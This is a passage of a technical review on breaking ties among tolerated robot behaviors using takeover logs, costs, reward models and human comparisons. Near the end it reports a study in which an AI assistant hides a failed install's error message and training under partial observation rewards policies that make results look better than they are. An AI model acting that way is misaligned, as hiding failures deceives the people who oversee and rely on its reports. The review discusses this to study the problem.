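| 32 | 1% ± 2 | 99% ± 0 |
| 64 | 2% ± 3 | 99% ± 1 |

RIFT also landed successfully 95 percent of the time when the supervisor overlooked 99 percent of the steps at which it should have intervened, compared with 20 percent for RLIF. False alarms did more harm than missed interventions, because each one ends the attempt and prevents anyone from observing what would have come next. With false alarms in 90 percent of attempts, RIFT succeeded 91 percent of the time, but at 99 percent its success rate fell to 61 percent, about the same as RLIF's.

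These results are strong, but the prior policies were imperfect copies of a policy that was optimal for the true reward, and the tests measured success by that same reward. So log π₀ contained information about the right answer by design. A real robot may have learned from someone whose preferences differ from the current operator's. The study had no human subjects, so it doesn't show how often that happens or how much it matters.

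In one experiment without the advantage, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch using only the intervention signal. It landed successfully in nearly half of its attempts, and RIFT didn't meaningfully change that rate. The prior policy contained only information already in the interventions, so it couldn't help choose among intervention-free behaviors. An engineer who trains a policy on a takeover log and then uses it as the prior for the same log should expect the same result.

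How the software treats an emergency stop also affects ties. If it treats the stop as the true end of the task, the robot loses all the reward it could have earned later, and this loss outweighs the prior policy. In a test with no penalty for interventions, the lander still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues recommend scoring the step before a stop as if the task had continued.

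They also found that the exact log-probabilities made training unstable, so they instead used a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the prior policy's usual action. For the mug, this would penalize A for its distance from D, and the penalty would be the same whether the prior policy had used A in 10 percent of attempts or never.

### Putting a price on time, force and smoothness

Another way to break ties is to write down what makes one successful run better than another. Any log with timestamps gives the duration. Smoothness usually means low jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and can be calculated from recorded joint angles. Measuring contact force requires a sensor or an estimate from the motors, and measuring energy requires a record of the power they draw. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) calculates five scores between 0 and 1 for each simulated run, including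 one for safety and one for stability. The stability score covers the smoothness of actions, reversals of direction, jitter and repeated switching of the gripper.

Such measurements rank runs without asking anyone, but Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Success*, note that combining them requires choices about scale and weight. Those choices can decide the ranking. Here are invented measurements for the five grasps:

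| Grasp | Ana's quality | Time | Peak contact force |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 6 s | 4 N |
| B | 0.80 | 5 s | 6 N |
| C | 0.60 | 4 s | 9 N |
| D | 0.52 | 3 s | 12 N |
| E | 0.30 | 2 s | 20 N |

Ana likes gentle handling, and her quality values fall as force rises. Let the cost of a grasp be

cost = time + w · force

where w is the number of seconds she would wait to avoid one newton of force. If w is 0, only speed counts, and the order of the four tolerated grasps is D, C, B, A, the exact reverse of Ana's. It stays that way until w reaches 1/3. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the cheapest grasp is B. Only above 1/2 does the cost reproduce her order. The flags are the same at every value of w, so they can't help to set it.

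At w = 0, grasp E has the lowest cost, but Ana interrupts it. A stated cost should therefore rank only the behaviors that the interventions have not ruled out. RIFT can accommodate this, since Pronovost and colleagues note that any additional information about the task can be added as an extra reward.

Energy and smoothness costs have their own biases. A slow grasp tends to have less jerk, but the motors use power every second they hold the arm up, so an energy cost may favor the fast grasp, while a smoothness cost would favor the slow one.

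### Counting the steps to success

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, use time as the cost in a large system from the company Physical Intelligence. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Training combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human takeovers. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at each step is

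r = 0 at the last step of a successful attempt

r = −C at the last step of a failed attempt, where C is a large constant

r = −1 at every other step

A successful attempt of 150 steps therefore scores about −150, and one of 300 steps scores about −300. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this score from the current images, in effect estimating how many steps remain until success. The researchers rescale its output by the length of the longest attempt at each task, so it lies between −1 and 0.

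Training then uses the value function to label each action. An action's advantage is the reward that follows it plus the value of the later state, minus the value of the state before it. If a movement takes 10 steps but brings success 25 steps closer by the value function's estimate, its advantage is +15. Actions with an advantage above a cutoff get the label "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with each action's label as an input. In use, it receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that had that label in training.

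Suppose the robot in the mug example acts 50 times a second, so that A takes 300 steps and D takes 150, and it has tried both equally often. At the start, the value function predicts the average, 225 steps. D finishes 75 steps sooner than predicted and A finishes 75 steps later. With a cutoff of zero, D becomes a positive example and A a negative one, although both succeeded without interruption. Training then favors D even though Ana prefers A, whereas the intervention flags alone would have favored neither.

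As intended, the method more than doubled throughput, meaning successful attempts per hour, on espresso making and on folding varied laundry, and it cut failures by about half. In a simpler task with T-shirts and shorts, the robots improved over two rounds of 300 attempts each without any human corrections. The first round raised the success rate above 90 percent, and the second mainly improved speed. Even when nearly every attempt succeeded, the time cost still ranked faster successes above slower ones. But the reported measures were speed and success, which don't show whether anyone preferred the faster folds.

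Amin and colleagues don't rely on takeovers for this because, they write, intervening is disruptive and even experts can't use it to improve subtle aspects of behavior such as overall speed. Corrections mostly fix large mistakes, and training always labels them as positive.

The success label can also encode a preference. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centered and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot met this standard 97 percent of the time. Ana could similarly label any grasp above 8 newtons a failure, which would rule out C and D. A and B would still pass, and the time cost would then favor B.

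### General-purpose reward models

A general-purpose reward model is a neural network that takes a video of a robot and its instruction as input and outputs a score. It seems to offer a ready-made measure of quality without anyone having to write a formula. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), recent large models mostly learn to predict task progress, preferences between videos, or success.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) score progress at the end of an attempt from 1 to 5. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes, and none did well across all tasks. Rewards from their own 8-billion-parameter model trained a physical robot better than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as rewards from people. Even a perfectly accurate progress score can't rank A and D, because both grasps pick up the mug and so complete the task.

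*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons between videos. Its model was trained on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. In successful demonstrations, the progress label for frame t of T is t/T. The comparisons pair a success with a failure or a less complete attempt, a video of the right task with one of the wrong task, or a normal video with one that runs partly backward. None of these pairs contains two complete successes that differ only in how well the robot performed.

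Robometer ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at the same task. The rankings were scored with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best RoboReward model scored 0.50. The result shows that Robometer can distinguish levels of completion. But Ana's and Ben's orders would get the same score on a test that only checks whether E comes last.

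Other tests have similar limits. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses Kendall's τ to measure how well a model separates successes from failures. *FLORA* (2026) reports a newer comparison on 567 trajectories from unfamiliar settings, in which the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra produced the best ranking, scoring 82.3 against 72.0 for FLORA's own specialized model. A high score for ranking successes and failures together doesn't imply a good ranking of the successes alone.

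Genua and colleagues tested that. Their method, SPECTRA, learns from 30 scripted demonstrations of each task in simulation. At each stage of a task, it finds the directions in which the relative positions of the gripper and objects hardly vary, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole. A new run loses points when it deviates in those directions by more than the demonstrations did. The researchers compared these scores with human judgments of runs by three learned policies, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. SPECTRA's correlation was 0.81 over all runs and 0.61 over the successful runs alone, both higher than for any other method they tried. The lower figure is the relevant one for ties because it leaves out the easy comparisons between success and failure. It comes from simulated tasks with rigid objects, so it may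 not carry over to cloth or liquids.

SPECTRA's own prior is that runs should resemble the demonstrations wherever the demonstrations resemble each other. If all 30 demonstrations used D, a run with A would lose points for gripping the mug in the wrong place. If they mixed A and D freely, the grip position would count as unconstrained, and both grasps could get full marks.

Reward models can also give failed attempts high scores. *CriticHack* (2026) examined nearly 21,000 attempts at a drawer task, 6,340 of them successful. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had failed by using the wrong object. In a sample of 512 attempts by the starting policy, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 37 percent of the time. It outscored other kinds of failure 91 percent of the time, so a check on those failures alone would have missed the problem.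 *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) warns more generally that a score may rise with motion, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos, as when a robot sweeps a rag across a table but leaves the stain.

### Choosing a prior

Each way of breaking the tie assumes something about the operator that the flags can't confirm, so any support has to come from elsewhere.

| What ranks the tolerated behaviors | Assumption | Outside evidence that would support it |
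|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | The demonstrators shared the operator's preferences and were free to act on them | Records of who gave the demonstrations and which grasps they could easily perform |
| Time | A saved second is worth whatever the robot gives up to save it | A production target or a queue of waiting work |
| Force or smoothness | The operator values gentle handling enough to wait for it | Breakages, wear, or load limits for the objects |
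| Energy | Power use matters more than small differences in handling | Battery life and time lost to charging |
| General-purpose reward model | Its scores follow this operator's idea of quality | A test on pairs of successful runs of the same task, ranked by the operator |

The evidence should bear on the comparison in doubt. A high success rate supports using the prior policy to complete the task, but not the policy's preference for D. Breakage records may show that 12 newtons is too much for a thin glass but makes no difference to a steel mug.

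The strength of a demonstration as evidence of preference depends on how easy each behavior was to demonstrate. Suppose that when both grasps are easy, people show their favorite 80 percent of the time and the other one 20 percent. Then a single demonstration of A quadruples the odds that the operator is Ana, from 3:1 to 12:1. If A is awkward to perform by remote control, Ana may show it 30 percent of the time and Ben 10 percent, with both showing D the rest of the time. A demonstration of A would still triple the odds, but a demonstration of D would lower them only from 3:1 to about 2.3:1, because both operators usually demonstrate D. A prior policy trained on such demonstrations would favor D for either operator, and RIFT would preserve that tendency.

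## Break ties with differences in when operators step in

We can use a log to rank more of the tolerated behaviors if the tolerance threshold varies. Suppose three operators take turns supervising one robot. They all share Ana's quality values, but their thresholds are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

| Operator's threshold | Leaves alone | Takes over during |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D | E |
| 0.70 | A, B | C, D, E |
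| 0.90 | A | B, C, D, E |

The most lenient operator's flags leave 24 possible orderings, as before. The flags of the operator at 0.70 show that A and B are better than C and D, and those of the operator at 0.90 show that A is better than B. Only the order of C and D is still unknown, so 2 orderings remain, and the combined log determines the order of nine of the ten pairs. The learner needs to know who supervised each run but not anyone's threshold.

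This works only if the operators rank the behaviors in the same order. Suppose the log instead combines flags from Ana, whose threshold is 0.50, and Ben, whose threshold is 0.70. Ana leaves A, B, C and D alone, and Ben leaves only C and D alone. A learner that assumes a shared order would infer that C and D are better than A and B, which is true for Ben but false for Ana. The learner can detect some disagreements, such as when one operator tolerates B but not C and another tolerates C but not B, because no shared order fits both. Ana's and Ben's flags contain no such conflict, so the learner cannot detect their disagreement.

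Strictness also has to be unrelated to which behaviors an operator sees. Suppose the log doesn't record who was on duty. The strictest operator supervised 90 of the 100 runs with B and 10 of the 100 runs with C, and the most lenient operator supervised the rest. If the strictest operator always takes over and the most lenient never does, B has a takeover rate of 90 percent and C has a rate of 10 percent, even though both operators prefer B. If the log included names, an engineer could compare B with C separately for each operator. The two grasps would then tie, which doesn't reveal the preference for B but doesn't reverse it either.

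### Whether operators differ in strictness

Real operators step in at different times when they watch the same behavior. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. The robot followed prerecorded movements, so everyone saw the same run until they intervened. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel, by giving the robot a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the 5 with a lot.

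This is roughly the variation that the three-operator example needs, but it may not come from different thresholds. Experienced participants waited partly because they expected the robot to free itself. One of them intervened and then said the robot would probably have corrected itself given more patience. A novice and an expert could dislike a stuck robot equally and still intervene at different times, because they differ on whether it will free itself. When Jiang and colleagues continued the simulation, the robot also did not cover significantly more area after a novice intervened than it did alone.

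The tunnel explained about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did, which is a good reason to compare operators only on the same behaviors. The group of experienced operators was small, and the analysis appears from the reported statistics to have treated each person's four interventions as independent. Jiang and colleagues didn't ask whether participants agreed on which stretches of driving were better, so the study doesn't test for a shared order.

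### One operator whose threshold varies

A single operator can provide the same kind of evidence if their threshold changes from run to run. Suppose Ana's threshold follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and each run gets a new value that has nothing to do with the grasp. She takes over when the threshold happens to be above the quality of the grasp:

P(I = 1 | x) = P(τ > u(x)) = 1 − Φ((u(x) − 0.50) / 0.10)

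Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Grasp | Quality | Standard deviations above the mean threshold | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.0003% |
| B | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.13% |
| C | 0.60 | 1.0 | 16% |
| D | 0.52 | 0.2 | 42% |
| E | 0.30 | −2.0 | 98% |

With a fixed threshold, A, B, C and D all had a takeover rate of zero. Now the rate falls whenever quality rises, so we could recover the whole order from a long enough log. The fixed-threshold proof no longer applies because the probability of a flag depends on how far a grasp is above the threshold, not only on whether it is above.

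How long the log has to be depends on the pair. If two grasps have takeover rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed with each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equal rates to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists.

| Pair | Difference in quality | Runs of each, standard deviation 0.10 | Runs of each, standard deviation 0.20 |
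|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.08 | 44 | 158 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 43 | 38 |
| A and B | 0.15 | about 5,850 | 197 |

The difference between A and B is almost twice as large as the difference between C and D, but it takes over a hundred times as many runs to find. At one attempt per minute, comparing A with B would take 195 hours of supervised grasping.

This is because thresholds high enough to separate A from B are very rare. If Ana never takes over during A, she has to take over during B at least six times for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. An 80 percent chance of at least six takeovers requires enough runs to expect about eight, and B causes only one in about 740 runs. An extra 0.01 of quality lowers the takeover rate by about 4 percentage points near the mean threshold, but by only about 0.04 points near B. If B had a quality of 0.90 instead of 0.80, separating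 it from A would take about 344,000 runs of each.

The right-hand column of the table shows that a less consistent operator can be more informative. Doubling the standard deviation makes C and D harder to tell apart, because the rates near the mean become more similar. But it cuts the runs needed for A and B by a factor of 30, since Ana has demanding days more often.

The threshold also has to reach the qualities being compared. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. Grasp D then has a takeover rate of 40 percent, close to the 42 percent in the normal case. But the threshold never rises above 0.60, so A, B and C all have a takeover rate of zero, and no amount of data would break the tie among them.

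### Random thresholds in engineering and economics

Electrical engineers add random variation to thresholds on purpose. A one-bit sensor records only whether a signal is above or below a threshold, which is usually zero, as *Low-rank Matrix Sensing With Dithered One-Bit Quantization* (2023) notes. With a threshold of zero, steady signals of 0.3 and 0.9 volts both always read as "above". *Exponential decay of reconstruction error from binary measurements of sparse signals* (2014) explains that such measurements lose all information about magnitude, and that adding random noise before the comparison makes the magnitude recoverable.

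Engineers call this technique dithering. In its basic form, described in *A Unified Approach to Uniform Signal Recovery From Non-Linear Observations* (2020), the threshold shifts by a random amount between −λ and λ. If λ is 1 volt, the 0.3-volt signal is above the threshold 65 percent of the time and the 0.9-volt signal is above it 95 percent of the time. The signal in volts is twice the fraction of time spent above the threshold, minus one, and a longer recording gives a more precise estimate.

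An engineer could try something similar with a robot by telling operators to step in only to prevent a failure on randomly chosen days, and to step in whenever they could clearly do better on the others. Random assignment would keep the operators' strictness unrelated to which behaviors the robot shows. In the ideal case, where Ana's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she takes over in 5 percent of A runs and 20 percent of B runs, and 73 runs of each are enough to distinguish them. The drawbacks are that distinguishing C from D now takes 601 runs of each, and that Ana takes over during the four grasps about twice as often as before. A real version would also be much cruder, because people can't apply a threshold of 0.73 on request.

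In dithering, the engineer knows the distribution of the threshold, but in an ordinary log nobody knows it, so the analysis has to rely on assumptions. Economists study this problem using binary response models, in which the outcome is yes or no depending on whether a hidden quantity exceeds a random threshold. In 1985, Manski examined how little one can assume about the randomness by allowing noise of any shape, which could even differ between cases, as long as its median was always zero. In the robot example, this means the operator's median threshold is the same for every behavior.

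A takeover rate above one half then shows that a behavior's quality is below the median threshold, and a rate below one half shows that it is above. The rates for grasps D, C, B and A are all below one half, so they show only that all four are above the median threshold, and the four are tied again. Manski showed that the data can still determine the weights in a weighted sum of features, like the small car's score function, if the features vary richly enough, but five fixed grasps don't provide that variety.

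Under the stronger assumption that the noise is normal with the same standard deviation for every behavior, the rates of 42 and 16 percent imply that C ranks above D. Even then, the log measures quality only relative to the noise. Doubling both the standard deviation and every grasp's distance from the mean threshold would leave the rates unchanged.

### MILE

Korkmaz and Bıyık build this kind of noise into their gating model. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

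P(takeover | s, a) = Φ([Q(s, a) − Q̂(s) − c] / σ)

Here, a is the action the operator would take in state s, and Q(s, a) is its long-run value. Q̂(s) is the average value of what the operator expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and σ is the amount of noise. The normal curve makes this a probit model. The full model averages over the actions the operator might take.

Suppose Ana would always use grasp A herself and always knows which grasp the robot is about to use. With c at 0.45 and σ at 0.10, the formula becomes Φ((0.50 − u(x)) / 0.10), which gives the same takeover rates as the varying threshold. So it has the same trouble with grasps A and B.

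MILE doesn't need a separate model of quality. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose actions with a probability proportional to exp(Q), which means that differences in value are differences in log-probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s)

Here, π is the policy that describes the operator's own choices. The method trains a neural network to represent π, and this network becomes the robot's new policy. A second network, the mental model, represents what the operator expects the robot to do. Training uses two equally weighted penalties, one for wrong predictions about whether the operator takes over and one for giving the operator's actions a low probability under the policy. Uninterrupted steps affect the policy through the first penalty.

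The flags therefore have to determine two networks at once. Ana's silence during D might mean that D is nearly as good as A, or only that she expected A. To help with this, the researchers showed operators of their physical robot three recordings of its initial behavior and started the mental model from the same recordings. They list as a limitation the assumption that operators predict the robot accurately.

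Accurate expectations can also hide a preference. If the robot uses A and D equally often from the same starting position, and Ana knows this, she expects an average quality of 0.735. Her chance of taking over is 0.9 percent whichever grasp comes next, because she decides before she sees it. Her takeovers can reveal a preference between the grasps only if she expects A in some situations and D in others. But those situations might differ in other ways that affect her decision.

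Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE in simulation on a spacecraft and three robot arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After one round of 15 attempts, MILE had the best results on every task, although HG-DAgger and two imitation methods tied with it on the spacecraft and RLIF tied with it on the peg. In a longer test on the drawer and the peg, with one attempt per round, MILE matched the supervising expert's success rate within ten rounds.

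The supervisor in these simulations was a program that used MILE's own gating model to decide when to intervene. The method therefore had the correct form of the noise, which it might not have with a person. The results show that the training procedure can use the information in silent steps if its model of the operator is right.

The experiments with people are better evidence about the model itself. In one, a person supervised a physical arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, and contributed three attempts per round. With MILE, the arm reached 80 percent success after four rounds, while the imitation methods improved little. In another, ten people supervised the same task and intervened in about 30 to 40 percent of time steps. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover.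 But nobody asked the participants to rank the attempts they had left alone, so the study doesn't show whether the model orders tolerated behaviors correctly.

The researchers set both c and σ by hand for each task because the log-probabilities have different scales in different tasks. For the drawer, c was 60 and σ was 75, so an operator with nothing to gain from taking over would still have a 21 percent chance of doing so. For the spacecraft, c was 3 and σ was 1, and the chance would be 0.1 percent. These settings affect how much a difference in takeover rates should count as a difference in quality, and they aren't recorded in the log.

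### How the noise determines the ranking

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, examine what choices reveal about preferences when random noise makes people choose inconsistently. If the noise can take any shape, as long as it averages out to zero, choice rates reveal no preferences. If the noise is symmetric, someone who picks x over y more than half the time prefers x. Choice rates reveal a preference between two options that were never offered together only if the noise has the same form and size in every choice. Economists call such noise Fechnerian, and the probit model is an example.

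At each moment of supervision, Ana chooses between taking over and leaving the robot alone. She never chooses directly between C and D. The log shows only that she takes over more often during D than during C, so ranking the two requires the Fechnerian assumption.

Without it, Ben could have produced Ana's rates. The noise columns in this table give the standard deviation of the threshold each operator applies to a grasp. The mean threshold is always 0.50.

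| Grasp | Takeover rate | Ana's quality | Ana's noise | Ben's quality | Ben's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0003% | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.13% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.033 |
| C | 16% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| D | 42% | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.25 |

The two logs would have the same rates no matter how long they were. An engineer might reasonably rule Ben out because a standard deviation of 2.25 is absurd on a scale from 0 to 1, but that would be a judgment about noise that isn't based on the flags.

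Much smaller differences in noise can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the gripper hides grasp D from the main camera, so an operator's judgments of D have a standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 0.10 for C. If the operator values D at 0.70 and C at 0.60, they will take over during 25 percent of D grasps and only 16 percent of C grasps, despite preferring D. A learner that assumes equal noise would rank C higher, and more data would increase its confidence in that ranking.

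Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite an example of this from economics. In a set of choices between risky options, assuming equal noise favored one family of theories, but that advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed unequal noise.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to decide. People generally decide faster when the difference between the options is larger, so response times contain information about the noise. If people choose x more often than y, and don't choose y much faster than x, we can conclude that they prefer x however the noise is distributed.

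This method needs the times of both kinds of decision, but a takeover log records only when operators took control, not when they decided to leave the robot alone. The missing times matter most for A, B, C and D, because operators more often leave the robot alone than take over in those cases. The method could rank the tolerated grasps only if operators pressed a button to approve a behavior.

### What prompts a takeover

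Takeover rates can rank behaviors by quality only if operators react to quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues designed their study to find out when people intervene. Eight participants, all somewhat familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised a robot that was still learning three simulated tasks, which involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. They watched through two camera views and took control with a 3D mouse. The arm's starting position and the goal stayed the same throughout each task.

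The researchers trained a reference policy for each task, which gave them a value for every state and action. They first compared the value of the robot's action with the value of the best action in the same state. The ratio was nearly the same at moments when people took over as at other moments. They then measured progress as the change in value over the last k steps:

progress = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ)

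Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for every participant and every task. Typically, the value had stopped rising or had started to fall.

This may be partly because a single action rarely makes much difference. If the discount factor is 0.99 and a poor action wastes one step, its value is still 99 percent of the best action's. A person would hardly notice one wasted step, but would notice thirty.

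Teegavarapu and colleagues list the probit model among the earlier approaches that their findings contradict, but on held-out data they tested a simpler rule based on the value of the current action, not MILE itself. The progress rule did better than that simpler rule, but only 18 percent of its predictions were correct, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing at the observed rate. Most of what determines the exact moment of a takeover is therefore unexplained. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state and misses, for example, people who wait to see if the robot recovers.

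The choice of gating model also affected which training methods looked best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by their success with four real supervisors on two tasks. The ranking was the same with a simulated supervisor that followed the progress rule, but HG-DAgger ranked too high with one that followed the action-value rule.

Jiang and colleagues found similar cues with a different kind of robot. Novices mentioned that it had stopped, was close to an obstacle or was returning to places it had already been. One participant had a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck. In a log with five entries per second, that delay is 50 to 100 entries between the start of the trouble and the flag. But Jiang and colleagues designed the tunnels so that the robot would get stuck, which may overstate the importance of progress, as may the instructions in the Teegavarapu study.

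If takeovers follow stalled progress, a ranking based on takeover rates may partly reflect speed. In the invented measurements from the cost example, the gentle grasp A takes six seconds and the rough grasp D takes three. Suppose Ana takes over in 20 percent of attempts that appear to stall and 1 percent of the others. The gripper closes so slowly in A that it often appears to stall, and for simplicity we can assume that every A grasp does and no D grasp does. A learner that assumes normal noise with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10 would then estimate a quality of 0.58 for A and 0.73 for D, although Ana's actual values are 0.95 and 0.52. About 37 runs of each grasp would usually make the wrong ranking statistically significant.

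Ana interrupts A even though she likes it best, perhaps because she can't yet tell that the arm is performing her favorite grasp and thinks it is stuck.

A better gating model could include both progress and quality, and compare grasps only when the robot seems to be advancing at the same rate. It is still unknown whether quality affects takeovers when progress is held constant. Under the progress rule, quality affects takeovers only through its effect on progress, and the study did not measure which successful behaviors the participants preferred.

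### Thresholds that drift

Random variation from run to run in the operators' threshold for stepping in helps break ties, but drift in the threshold over time can produce a wrong ranking, because the robot's behavior usually changes over the same period.

The study by Wang and colleagues suggests that the robot's competence is one cause of drift, since people were less tolerant of the competent robot. When the motion was direct, they corrected the competent robot with 14 percent of its planned path left, compared with 5 percent for the incompetent robot. Trust may still affect the threshold for stepping in, but apparently not simply by making people more patient. The differences in missed and unnecessary corrections also remained when the researchers left out the first 32 of the 64 attempts, so first impressions don't fully explain them.

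Neither Wang and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of fatigue. Missed corrections fell during the Wang study's sessions, the opposite of what fatigue would cause, but a session of about an hour is a poor guide to an eight-hour shift.

Suppose Ana's mean threshold rises from 0.45 in the robot's first month to 0.65 in its second because she has come to expect more. The standard deviation is 0.10 in both months. The robot mostly used D in the first month, and after an update it mostly uses C.

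| Grasp | Takeover rate in month 1 | Takeover rate in month 2 | Share of runs in month 1 | Overall takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7% | 69% | 10% | 63% |
| D | 24% | 90% | 90% | 31% |

In each month, Ana interrupts D more often than C, in line with her preferences. Over both months combined, she interrupts C twice as often as D, because most of the C runs came after she became stricter. An engineer who compares overall rates would conclude that the update made the robot worse.

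Comparing the grasps within each month gives the right order. This requires a log with dates, policy versions and operators' names, and at least one month in which the robot used both grasps. Shorter periods allow less drift but contain fewer runs, and having fewer runs matters most for pairs that are already hard to separate.

Drift can also help distinguish between grasps far above the usual threshold. If a long record of good work raised Ana's mean threshold to 0.80, she would take over during half of the B grasps and 7 percent of the A grasps, and 14 runs of each would be enough to tell them apart. But the robot has to keep using both grasps after she becomes stricter. If the latest update has already removed B, she will only take over more often during A.

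## Break ties by asking people or studying their corrections

In the earlier example, it took 195 hours of supervised grasping to tell grasp A from grasp B by takeover rates. An engineer could instead show Ana a short video of each grasp and ask which she prefers. That takes her less than a minute, and it works even for grasps she would never interrupt. People also give evidence of their preferences without being asked, through how they correct the robot and perhaps through their facial expressions.

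### Pairwise comparisons

People don't always give the same answer twice, especially when two behaviors are almost equally good. The logistic choice model allows for this:

P(x over y) = σ(β · [G(x) − G(y)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

G is the return, or total reward, of a whole run. For a single grasp, we can treat G as the quality u. β measures how consistent the person's choices are. When β is 0, they choose at random, and when it is very high, they almost always choose the better run.

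Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, restate a result by Skalse and colleagues about this model. If we know β and the choice probabilities for all pairs of possible runs, we know the return of every run up to an additive constant. The proof inverts σ:

G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) · log[P / (1 − P)]

For example, if β is 10 and Ana picks A over D 98.7 percent of the time, the difference in quality is 0.43.

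If we don't know β, we can still learn the order of the runs, but, as with takeover rates, we can measure the differences only relative to the noise. Comparisons also can't determine the additive constant. Adding 0.3 to the quality of all five grasps wouldn't change any of Ana's answers, so comparisons alone can't show which grasps she would interrupt. The takeover log supplies that information, so it is worth keeping.

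Direct comparisons also avoid the equal-noise assumption that takeover rates needed. If the noise is symmetric, they can show which grasp Ana prefers. Only the estimate of how much she prefers it depends on the logistic formula.

If the answers contain no errors, n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ orderings, because each answer has two possible outcomes. Four tolerated grasps have 24 orderings, and four answers can distinguish only 16, so we need at least five answers to order them. Five are enough because we can compare A with B and C with D, then merge the two ordered pairs with at most three more comparisons.

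| Tolerated grasps | Comparisons for a full order | Comparisons to find the favorite |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 5 | 3 |
| 10 | at least 22 | 9 |
| 20 | at least 62 | 19 |

Finding only the favorite is cheaper because each of the other grasps has to lose just once.

Real answers contain errors, so an engineer has to repeat questions. The next table assumes that β is 10, which means the noise in Ana's answers has a standard deviation of about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for her takeovers in the earlier example. The chances of a false alarm and of a missed difference are the same as before.

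| Pair | Difference in quality | Chance that Ana picks the better grasp | Comparisons needed | Runs of each grasp needed with takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 | 82% | about 17 | about 5,850 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 88% | about 11 | 43 |
| C and D | 0.08 | 69% | about 52 | 44 |

Comparisons help most with A and B, because a comparison's usefulness depends on the difference between the grasps, not on how far both are above the threshold. They have no great advantage for C and D, which are close to the threshold and often provoke takeovers anyway. Repeated answers have to be independent, and asking again adds little if Ana remembers her last choice, so each question should use new recordings of the same two grasps.

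She also has to see whatever matters to her. Lang and colleagues mainly study what happens when people judge behavior that they can only partly observe. In one of their examples, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails, but hides the error message. A person who compares the logs prefers the attempt without a visible error, and training rewards the assistant for hiding it. They prove that when such feedback leads to a suboptimal policy, the policy makes its results look better than they are, gives up some real performance to make a good impression, or does both. (The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person.)

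A video of a steel mug doesn't show whether the gripper is squeezing it with 4 newtons or 12. Ana might choose D because it looks quick and tidy, even though she would dislike it if she knew the force. An engineer who has force readings should show them next to the video.

### Graded ratings

Rating one run at a time takes less viewing than comparing two. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) probably did the largest study of this kind on successful robot runs, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*. They ran three vision-language-action models on four simulated tasks, with 500 scenes per task, and collected 908 runs that an automatic check had counted as successes. Two engineers rated every run as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled their disagreements.

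The criteria for picking up an object were roughly these:

| Rating | Criteria |
|---|---|
| High | The robot moves directly to the object and lifts it without hesitating or dropping it, and the object stays stable |
| Medium | The robot may hesitate or drop the object once, and succeeds on the first or second try |
| Low | The robot is very slow, drops the object several times or repeatedly fails to lift it |

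Other tasks had further criteria. To get a high rating for moving one object near another, the robot also had to avoid hitting anything and keep the moved object in its original orientation.

Of the 908 successful runs, 404 were rated high quality, 197 medium and 307 low. So about a third of the runs with the best possible success label got the low rating. The ratings also changed how the models compared. On the task of putting one object inside another, a model called π₀ succeeded 72 times and SpatialVLA 42 times, but they had nearly the same number of high-quality runs, 25 and 24.

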